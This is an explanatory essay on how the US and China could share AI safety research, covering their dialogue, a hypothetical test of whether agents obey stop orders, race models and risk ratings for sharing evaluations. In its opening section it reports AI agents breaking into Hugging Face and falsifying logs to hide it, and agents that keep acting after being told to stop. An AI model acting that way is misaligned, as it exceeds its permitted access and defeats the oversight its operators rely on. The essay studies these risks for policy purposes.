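# International research protocols for AI safety: how rival states could share methods, data and results

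## What is a research protocol between rival states, and where do the talks stand?

An international research protocol is a written agreement between institutions in different countries on how they will conduct research, who may see what during the work, and what they may publish. The research may be joint, with both teams working on the same AI model, or parallel, with each team following the same procedure at home and comparing results. Most such agreements don't involve foreign ministries. They become a concern for governments when the countries are rivals and compete over the subject of the research, as the United States and China do over AI.

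The United States and China have not announced a joint research protocol on AI safety. As of late November 2026, they have a dialogue, a promise of a channel for reporting incidents, and some spoken commitments about human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the word "protocol" more loosely in May 2026. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, he told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, in particular to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That would be a policy arrangement, and it would not set out how two laboratories should run a test.

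### What the two sides would study

The subject matter is technical AI safety. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses the term for research in computer science, engineering, mathematics and similar fields that aims to make AI systems safer. Sharing information about how each country regulates AI may also be useful, but the term doesn't cover it.

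An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or command line, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. To illustrate the remaining terms, suppose an American and a Chinese institute want to know whether AI agents stop when told to, and call their project the stop-instruction test. Governments have some reason to care about the result of such a test. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has since named uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible subject for the US-China talks.

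The stop-instruction test would be an evaluation, meaning a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The testers would give an agent a long job, such as tidying a company's file server, then order it to stop halfway through and record everything it did next. To give the testers access to a model, a developer can let them send it instructions and read its replies, or it can hand over the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run or alter the model without the developer's permission, so developers guard them closely.

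The natural parties to such a project are AI safety institutes, which are government-backed bodies that test AI systems. Their official names vary. The British and American ones are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, respectively.

### Four layers of agreement

News reports on diplomacy tend to run together several kinds of document that do quite different jobs.

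The top level is the political declaration. For instance, two presidents agree that AI should stay under human control, and their governments publish the statement. This can give officials permission to start work, but it contains no practical instructions for laboratories.

The next level down is the umbrella science agreement, in which two governments set general terms for work between their agencies and scientists, including which bodies may sign, who owns an invention, and how either side can withdraw. Such an agreement makes projects easier to start but doesn't select any. The United States and China first signed one in 1979.

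The project agreement commits specific institutions to a single study. For the stop-instruction test, it would specify the two institutes, the models under test, which staff may see each model and each set of results, the security rules for the files, and who must approve publication.

The test plan is the technical document, and it should be detailed enough for a competent outsider to follow it and get the same result. It specifies the agent's task, when and how the stop order is given, the number of runs, and what counts as stopping. The definition of stopping can by itself change the result. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent halts at once in 60, finishes its current command and then halts in 30, and carries on in 10. A team that counts halting after the current command as stopping will report a success rate of 90%, while a team that requires an immediate halt will report 60%.

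A full research protocol consists of the project agreement and the test plan. Political declarations and umbrella agreements can make one easier to reach, but they can also be in place for years without leading to any projects.

American and Chinese researchers also work together without a summit behind them. Bucknall and colleagues report that they collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety papers, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner and kept that place through 2022, the last complete year of the data, although most American work in the field has no foreign co-author. The same paper describes cooperation between the two governments as far more limited. A university team can study models that are already public, but access to an unreleased model or a government's private test questions has to be agreed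 by someone with authority over them.

Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish three words that officials use almost interchangeably. *Coordination* means that several parties acknowledge a shared view, or agree on a common goal and pursue it separately. The paper's example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement on AI, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent about how to develop and use AI, without any joint effort to act on it. *Collaboration* means pursuing the goal together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did in a joint testing exercise. *Cooperation* covers both. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that scholars have not settled on these meanings, but the distinction is useful here because a research protocol can serve either coordination or collaboration. If each institute runs the stop-instruction test on its own country's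 models and they swap only the scores, they are coordinating, though under an unusually detailed text. Having a mixed team test one model would be collaboration, and would make questions of access and secrecy much harder.

### The talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

AI first became a subject of a US-China summit in November 2023, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California. Officials followed up with talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. The Chinese delegation included officials from the Foreign Ministry, the science, industry and planning ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Chinese government described the talks as "in-depth, professional and constructive"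 and used the occasion to call for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) rates the meeting's outcomes as modest. The choice of delegates may have been part of the problem. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The list of Chinese ministries looks more technical than that, so the complaint is probably about who led. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. That department handles relations with the United States and would not normally know how to design an evaluation.

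In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the two countries would also avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. Asia Society reports only the point about the decision, and calls it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached. Either way, it is a political declaration with no text on how one side would check the other.

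The official talks in Geneva then stopped after the US government changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how Washington had staffed them. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers went more than two years without an official dialogue while incidents with advanced systems grew more frequent. Xiao is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

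Donald Trump and Xi restarted the process in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed that their governments should talk about AI, as the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators then met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. According to the Chinese Commerce Ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed at those meetings to establish an AI dialogue under the existing trade consultations and held its first session. Xi's state visit to Washington followed immediately, and each government published its own summary of the results.

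The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Its passage on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text is point 7 of Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). China's State Council posted the same wording, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

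| | The White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "The two countries established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "The two sides agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
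| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two versions are so similar that they were clearly negotiated line by line. Research and testing appear in neither passage. To "exchange views" is about the weakest commitment the governments could have made. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at the time that neither government had explained which incidents would go through the channel or what a notification would contain.

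The difference between SI and AI is mostly cosmetic. Trump uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. AI researchers, however, have long used "superintelligence" more narrowly, for a system that surpasses people in practically every intellectual field. A project agreement that used the American term in one language and the Chinese term in the other would need a definition clause, or the parties could later disagree about whether the agreement covers an ordinary AI agent.

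The choice of negotiators probably matters more. Bessent and He are responsible for trade, which gives the AI dialogue senior backing and a calendar of meetings. It also means the same officials handle AI safety and tariffs. A test plan needs engineers, and Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel would need dedicated technical staff. Neither government has said publicly which institute would supply them.

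Bessent came closest to the subject of research protocols on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and to do the same for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes these words from his prepared remarks. This is one side's expectation, and taken at face value it describes coordination, in which each government explains how it tests and then runs its own tests. An honest exchange would still be a first step toward a common test plan, because two institutes could hardly draft one without knowing each other's procedures.

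Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting amid new American restrictions on AI chips. Xi called on both countries to work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

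Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but his wording shifted. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans would be involved in "any military decisions", and later that no "major military operation" would start without a human involved, which is a much narrower commitment. His reported remarks do not mention the exchange of testing practices that he had announced ten days earlier.

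Several outlets also reported that Trump and Xi had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI. The source is Trump's own spoken account of a private conversation. He told NBC that safety measures, at least on a minimal basis, were a positive thing, but when asked what they would involve, he said the two of them had not gone into definitions. The exchange appears in a Czech report, iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, and a Romanian one, *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did adopt a written declaration in Shenzhen, but the Romanian report lists its subjects as strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations. Trump's tone has still changed since September, when, according to The Straits Times, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because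 he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to hold their fourth meeting of the year. AsiaOne describes tariffs and the trade truce as the business left for Miami. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. Some Chinese experts propose more, though still cautiously. A Tsinghua scholar cited in the newsletter aisafetychina considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and instead proposes narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. The stop-instruction test would be one such project.

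### Who meets where

The bilateral dialogue is one of several forums where the two countries' officials or scientists could take up such a project. The forums differ a good deal in who attends and what they produce.

Governments that test AI systems have their own forum, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. This is the only forum covered here whose members have run common tests using an agreed method, so it has produced what can be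 called a research protocol, though among governments that are mostly allies or friends.

Chinese and American experts meet in track-two dialogues, which are talks between specialists who do not formally represent their governments. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and national security for seven years. Edelman, speaking for the American side in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), describes its setting as "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest" and says the ups and downs of the political relationship are among its main obstacles. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from China and Western countries and have issued a series of consensus statements, which Bucknall and colleagues cite among the calls for cooperation. In April 2025, Singapore hosted a scientific exchange that included Chinese and American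 researchers and produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities.

The United Nations has the widest membership and is Beijing's preferred venue. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, assesses and reports on existing research but does not run tests of its own.

If an American and a Chinese institute wanted to start the stop-instruction test now, they could therefore quote statements from the track-two meetings and cite a topic on the Singapore list. They could also model their paperwork on that of an existing network, but only one of them belongs to it.

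## Why would rivals share safety research, and why might they refuse?

A government that offers to help a rival's engineers has to justify that help at home. Bucknall and colleagues list four reasons why rivals have cooperated on strategic technology anyway, and all four apply to AI to some extent.

### Four reasons to cooperate

Some risks are beyond the control of any one state. For instance, the United States and China have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, since criminals can move the money across borders. A misbehaving AI agent can cross borders just as easily. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Australia can do little on its own about how an American company tests its agents.

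A country that leads in a technology may also want its rival to handle it more safely. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Bucknall and colleagues think the same reasoning could apply to a technique that keeps AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval, provided that sharing it lowers the risk for everyone and reveals nothing sensitive.

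Rivals sometimes cooperate to avoid misreading each other. The Open Skies Treaty makes the behaviour of rival militaries more predictable by letting its members fly unarmed aircraft, with sensors of an agreed resolution, over each other's territory. Sharing results from the stop-instruction test could also reduce misreading. If officials found a foreign AI agent in a power company's network, knowing how often such agents carry on after an order to stop would help them tell an accident from an attack.

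The remaining motive is cost. The International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor were too expensive for one country, so rivals paid for them together. Checking whether agents stop is very cheap by comparison, so cost is probably the weakest motive for sharing safety research.

### A simple decision rule

Whether these benefits justify a project depends on what the rival learns along the way. As a rough rule, a state gains from sharing if

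$$\Delta p \times L > C$$

where $\Delta p$ is the amount by which sharing lowers the probability of a serious accident, $L$ is the loss the state itself would suffer in that accident, and $C$ is the cost to it of whatever the rival learns.

Suppose the American institute has found a way to make agents halt more reliably and is deciding whether to give it to the Chinese institute. Suppose also that an accident would do the United States 100 units of harm. If sharing lowers the probability of an accident by 2 percentage points, the expected benefit is 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. If the expected harm from leaks is 0.5 units, sharing leaves the United States better off by 1.5 units.

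Now suppose that both countries feel reassured and deploy their agents sooner and in riskier jobs, and that this cancels 1.6 of the gain. The remaining 0.4 is less than the harm from a leak, which is still 0.5, so the institute should keep the method to itself. With these numbers, sharing is worthwhile as long as faster deployment cancels less than 1.5, or three quarters of the original gain.

The rule doesn't require goodwill, since each state counts only its own losses. But each state has to apply the rule using its own estimates, and a joint project needs both to expect a net benefit. These estimates are also guesses, since nobody can estimate the probability of an AI disaster to within 2 percentage points. The rule still helps show what people disagree about, because most objections to sharing amount to a claim that $C$ is large or that $\Delta p$ is small.

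### When safer systems lead to faster deployment

People who feel safer often take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. In the usual examples, seatbelts and bicycle helmets, the effect reduces the safety benefit but doesn't eliminate it. Competition can make the effect worse.

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a formal model of how competing AI companies trade off safety against performance, which the group Modeling Cooperation turned into an interactive web app. In the model, a safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer. A company can keep the extra safety, or it can use the breakthrough to build a more powerful and riskier system in order to beat its competitors. If competition is strong enough, companies may increase performance until the systems they deploy are as risky as before.

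The exception is a company that already operates at the limit of performance, where going further is prohibitively expensive. It cannot trade a safety breakthrough for more performance, so any improvement in safety reduces risk. Safety research therefore helps most when companies are already reckless. Moderately careful companies may use a series of small safety improvements to increase performance, leaving total safety unchanged until they reach the limit.

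*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing for a military or political advantage. In this model, a safety improvement can do harm. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which rises at random over time. In every period a state can wait, use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version (if it has one) that it understands better. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race and more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster, which gives states a reason to wait. A disaster lowers each state's utility by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's utility by *e*, called enmity, which is between 0 and 1, so losing is always better than a disaster.

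In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is at level 2 while the other is at level 1. If the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20% per attempt, both states can hold off using it until one of them reaches level 3. If the risk is below about 17%, both use it straight away. With the other values the authors chose, an improvement that cuts the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% therefore raises the probability that the race ends in disaster from roughly 4% to 17%. The risk per attempt would have to fall to about 5% to bring that probability back down to around 5%.

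More enmity between states never makes the race safer. But safety research is more likely to help very hostile states, because they use the most powerful versions of their AI anyway and so have less caution to lose.

The example should be read cautiously. Stafford and colleagues assume a fixed rate of progress, and they look at the least dangerous outcome that rational players could reach, which real governments may miss. Modeling Cooperation notes that, in the companies' version, a rise in total risk depends on two restrictive assumptions and is highly unlikely in practice. Losing part of the benefit is much more plausible. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small advances until they have one large enough to reduce the risk substantially, but they don't conclude that safety research is harmful.

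For the United States and China, then, the risk of sharing safety research depends a lot on how much the fear of accidents still restrains them. Stafford and colleagues point out that major powers have refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. A method that made agents somewhat better at stopping could remove that fear before the weapons are safe enough to use. The danger is smaller for a commercial agent that its developer was going to release anyway.

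Joint tests may also reveal how capable the rival's systems are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models what states do with such knowledge. States may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drastically cut safety to win. On balance, the race is less risky when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except where a small lead largely decides who wins. Unfortunately, many people in both capitals see AI as that kind of race.

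### The American objections

The most common objection concerns relative gains. A project can make both countries safer and still leave one of them worse off in the competition. Bessent called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world" on AI in May, Semafor reported. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. Sharing safety research can threaten that lead because some of it also improves performance, so it may help a rival build a better product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers.

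One reply is that the danger posed by Chinese models is a reason to help make them safer. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Such weapons could harm Americans too. Incidents inside China could also affect Americans, since an attack that shut down much of Chinese manufacturing would affect the whole world economy.

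Keeping a rival behind also carries risks. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the most dangerous competitor can be a hostile laggard with a decent chance of winning if it cuts corners. A laggard with no chance gives up, and one that catches up can be more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides a little experimental support for this. Participants who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more than those who were ahead, although people playing a game are a poor stand-in for governments. According to VOA, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire describes China as behind but still close enough to believe it can catch up, which is worryingly similar to the dangerous case in the model.

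Theft is a more concrete worry. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a joint study of how AI might attack a country's infrastructure could require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, and that a partner could plant a backdoor, or hidden means of access, in jointly built software. States could reduce these risks by choosing topics and methods that don't need such access. In the parallel version of the stop-instruction test, the two sides exchange only the procedure and scores, so there is little to steal. Talks can also supply information legitimately. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argue that safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably make the same argument about what Beijing learns of America's.

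Others fear that safety talks will end up slowing the leader. *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Trump objected in September to both new guardrails and calls to slow AI development. Bessent said the same month, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a think tank that quotes the remark, thinks the administration should talk to Beijing about pacing anyway. Its logic seems right, because an objection that depends on China refusing to pause is a reason to ask China to agree to one. The fear applies far more to a pause than to research, since two institutes can agree on how to test an agent without agreeing on when anyone may release it.

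The objection that China might not comply is harder to answer. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. The Los Angeles Times reports that top American officials doubt whether anyone could credibly enforce or verify an agreement.

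Sharing research depends somewhat on compliance, though less than a treaty does. Much of the gain from sharing a safety method comes from the rival using it. In the first version of the worked example, where the gain is 2 and the loss from a leak is 0.5, sharing is worthwhile if the chance that China will use the method is greater than one in four. A pessimist about Chinese intentions could accept those odds. If faster deployment has already cut the gain to 0.4, sharing is not worthwhile even if China is certain to use the method. According to VOA, McGuire himself said that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

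### The Chinese objections

Chinese suspicions partly mirror American ones. Some Chinese commentators fear that sharing safety data is a ruse to obtain China's technical secrets, according to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, says in the same article that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have left officials wary of any deal that could slow China's development or lock it into second place.

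Export controls are a current reason for this wariness. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that Chinese state media accuse the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese observers also think Washington tends to propose guardrails when its lead is small and turn to pressure when its lead is large.

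These observers have some reason for their suspicion, since McGuire openly recommends combining talks with maximum pressure. Supporters of joint research can't promise an end to the chip controls, but they can offer a project whose terms are the same for both sides and don't restrict what either may build. Theft is also less of a concern for models that Chinese developers have already released openly, since American researchers can test those without anyone's permission.

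China also has reasons to want the results. Its spy chief warned in a September article that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and an American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, says that China has consistently asked for technical engagement instead of politicised discussion. It also concedes that Beijing has not published a clear agenda, which leaves the United States to shape the talks. Drafting a test plan would be a good way for China to correct that.

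### Should joint research lead to a binding agreement?

Some supporters see joint research as preparation for a treaty. Bucknall and colleagues expect states to trust a verification method more if they developed it together, and note that joint American and Soviet work on nuclear verification helped later arms control.

The most ambitious proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a coalition that bans large AI training runs, sends inspectors to data centres and builds up to the full agreement in stages. They admit that the United States would lose its technological lead, that inspections could lead to leaks, and that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

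Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a reason to want limits on speed in addition to safety research. In his model of three competing laboratories, the probability of a catastrophe is 75% if they race. Making every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, lowers this to 53.6%. A shared limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1%. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario and calls his numbers illustrative, so the gap between these results is a poor forecast. The mechanism, that safety work doesn't reduce each laboratory's reward for arriving first, is more persuasive.

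A binding deal may not need perfect monitoring either. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, models a bargain in which the leader shares some technology and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. The shared knowledge keeps the laggard able to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal. Cash payments don't, because a leader that gets far enough ahead can stop paying. When the prize for winning is high, however, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. It also requires the leader to hand over real capabilities, which is much more than Washington would have to share under a safety protocol.

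The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* takes the opposite view, that the two sides should talk but sign nothing. R Street argues that naval treaties could limit the tonnage of warships, but AI has no equivalent quantity to count. It also thinks the US Treasury should not set technical norms for AI safety. Scher and colleagues, however, would count the arithmetic operations used to train a model and prohibit new training runs that use more than 10²⁴. But they acknowledge that nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and that better algorithms keep making models of a given scale more capable. The limit would need more regular revision than limits on warship tonnage did.

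In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy proposes that the two countries start by exchanging information about risks and ways of assessing them, with no expectation of an agreement at this stage. This is probably the better approach for a first project. A Chinese institute that suspects a trap and an American one whose government has ruled out a pause could both join the stop-instruction test, provided the project agreement doesn't oblige either government to act on the score.

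## Which safety research can be shared at low risk?

The risk of sharing depends mostly on what the two institutes work on. A rival learns little of use from a common definition of an AI incident, but a great deal from a joint study of how to attack a power grid. Bucknall and colleagues name four risks that a state runs when it works with a rival, and estimate how serious each one is in four areas of safety research. They estimate $C$ in the decision rule, but not the benefit.

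### The four risks

One risk is that joint work advances the global frontier of AI capabilities. A safety method can improve a system's performance directly, and it can also make the system suitable for jobs that its developer would otherwise have avoided. A state that wants to keep such gains to itself has a reason not to cooperate. If the gains would be dangerous no matter who had them, that may be a reason not to do the research, even alone.

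A separate risk is that cooperation can help the rival more than it helps one's own side. If a joint project teaches both countries a technique that lets their agents finish 10% more tasks, the frontier advances but the gap between the countries stays the same. If the American laboratories already knew the technique, only the Chinese laboratories improve, which narrows the gap slightly without moving the frontier. The rival may gain from the project's results or from the knowledge and equipment it can use during the work.

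Joint work can expose secrets about sensitive technologies other than AI, such as the layout of a computer network or the methods of a weapons laboratory. It can also give a hostile partner chances to do harm, such as by planting a backdoor in shared software or misusing shared computers. Bucknall and colleagues don't claim these four risks are the only ones.

### The four areas

Their ratings run from minimal to moderate, and nothing gets a rating above moderate.

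| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps the rival relatively more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |
| Codified protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate | Minimal/moderate |

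Verification mechanisms are technical procedures for checking claims about AI, for example that a data centre holds a certain number of chips. They are relatively low-risk to share because a verifier only has to confirm or refute a specific claim, such as that a developer used a given dataset to train a model. An open-ended investigation into what data went into the model may reveal other information as well. The parties can also agree to check only properties that all of them already know about.

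Some verification work is riskier to share. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, can reveal properties that the developers didn't know about, though it is nowhere near ready for language models. Engineers who want to build a verification device into AI chips may need to know in detail how the chips work, but some proposed devices work independently of the chip's design. Inspectors who count chips in a data centre will also see its security systems. A partner could hide a backdoor in a jointly built tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues think open development, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would make this harder.

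Protocols here are written procedures and best practices for a whole industry or group of states, a much broader category than a research protocol for a single study. Examples are the safety frameworks in which developers set out precautions for dangerous models, common rules for reporting incidents, security standards for model weights, and joint reviews of published research. All four ratings are minimal because drafters mostly write down what everyone involved already knows and don't need access to an AI system to do it.

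Protocols still carry risks. Detailed best practices for national security could give away secrets, and a standard for protecting model weights could reveal weak points in existing defences if it went beyond general principles. States also use standards to help their own firms. World Trade Organization rules require members to use international standards in place of domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues say this helps Chinese actors justify making foreign companies in China follow standards that those actors pushed through the International Telecommunication Union. They regard such misuse as the exception, but warn that politics could make a protocol less scientific.

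Infrastructure covers the computers, software and organisations that safety researchers use, but not the AI systems they study. It gets the worst ratings because it has so many other uses. A computing cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a dangerous model, and a cluster that extends a national facility may reveal how that facility works. Sharing a cluster is a partial safeguard, since each country might notice if the other used it to get ahead. General testing software, such as the British institute's Inspect or Project Moonshot from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, is much less of a problem. Joint tests of systems that monitor AI models also seem to avoid most of the risks of testing the models themselves.

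Sharing evaluations can help a rival improve its models, although the evaluations themselves only measure a model. Testers use elicitation techniques to draw out a model's best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to make its own models more capable. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and the standing instructions of some reasoning models now include the phrase. A numerical test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants to build that ability a way to measure progress.

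The risk of sharing an evaluation also depends on what it tests. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks draws on specialist knowledge of attacks, whereas a test for false or biased answers doesn't. If a joint test gives one side access to the other's model, that side could also do some harm, although Bucknall and colleagues think it unlikely that the harm would go completely unnoticed. They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols, but they don't advise states to avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations.

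### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings are the judgement of 22 researchers. Each rating comes with a reason, but no rule separates minimal from moderate risk, so another group could accept the same reasons and fill in the table differently. All 22 researchers work at institutions in North America and Europe, and a Chinese official might well disagree with them about what is sensitive.

Bucknall and colleagues don't treat the areas quite the same way either. For protocols, they note that the parties could avoid any subject that touches on national security, and they rate what is left. They do much the same when they rate how much verification could advance capabilities. For evaluations, they rate the risk of exposing secrets as moderate because some tests deal with weapons and cyberattacks, although the parties could avoid those tests just as easily. If they left those tests out, evaluations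 would probably look about as safe as verification. The differences within each area seem larger than the differences between areas. A joint test for biased answers is surely safer than a joint design for a device inside an AI chip.

Protocols rank as the safest research to share partly by definition. If a protocol only codifies what both sides already know, neither can learn anything from it, whatever the subject. But the two sides rarely know the same things. Suppose American engineers have a better way of cutting off an agent's access to its tools, and the Chinese side proposes that the protocol require the best known method. The Americans must then either reveal their method or sign a text they know is second-rate, so the safest protocols may be those with the least content.

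Bucknall and colleagues leave the task of estimating the benefits of sharing to future research. A government that looked only at risk would choose to share a glossary over the method that makes agents halt more reliably. In the units of the earlier worked example, the glossary might bring an expected benefit of 0.05 and an expected harm of 0.01, for a net gain of 0.04, while the method's net gain is 1.5. Estimating the benefits would be difficult even without a rival, however. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) name uncertainty about technical research directions as one obstacle to work on AI reliability and security.

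### What other lists recommend

A much larger group has drawn up research priorities with competing countries in mind. In May 2026, more than 100 people from AI developers, universities, government bodies and civil society in 13 countries met in Singapore for two days to update the 2025 Singapore Consensus. The steering committee included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two prominent Western computer scientists, and Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from China. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei contributed, as did people from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, but the list of contributors includes nobody from the American institute.

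The first draft drew on the 2025 text, the International AI Safety Report (a scientific review backed by 29 national governments) and other recent research agendas. It was then revised through several rounds of comments from the committee and participants. This kind of process tends to produce a long list that nobody strongly objects to, and the contributors admit that they don't all agree on how to rank the items.

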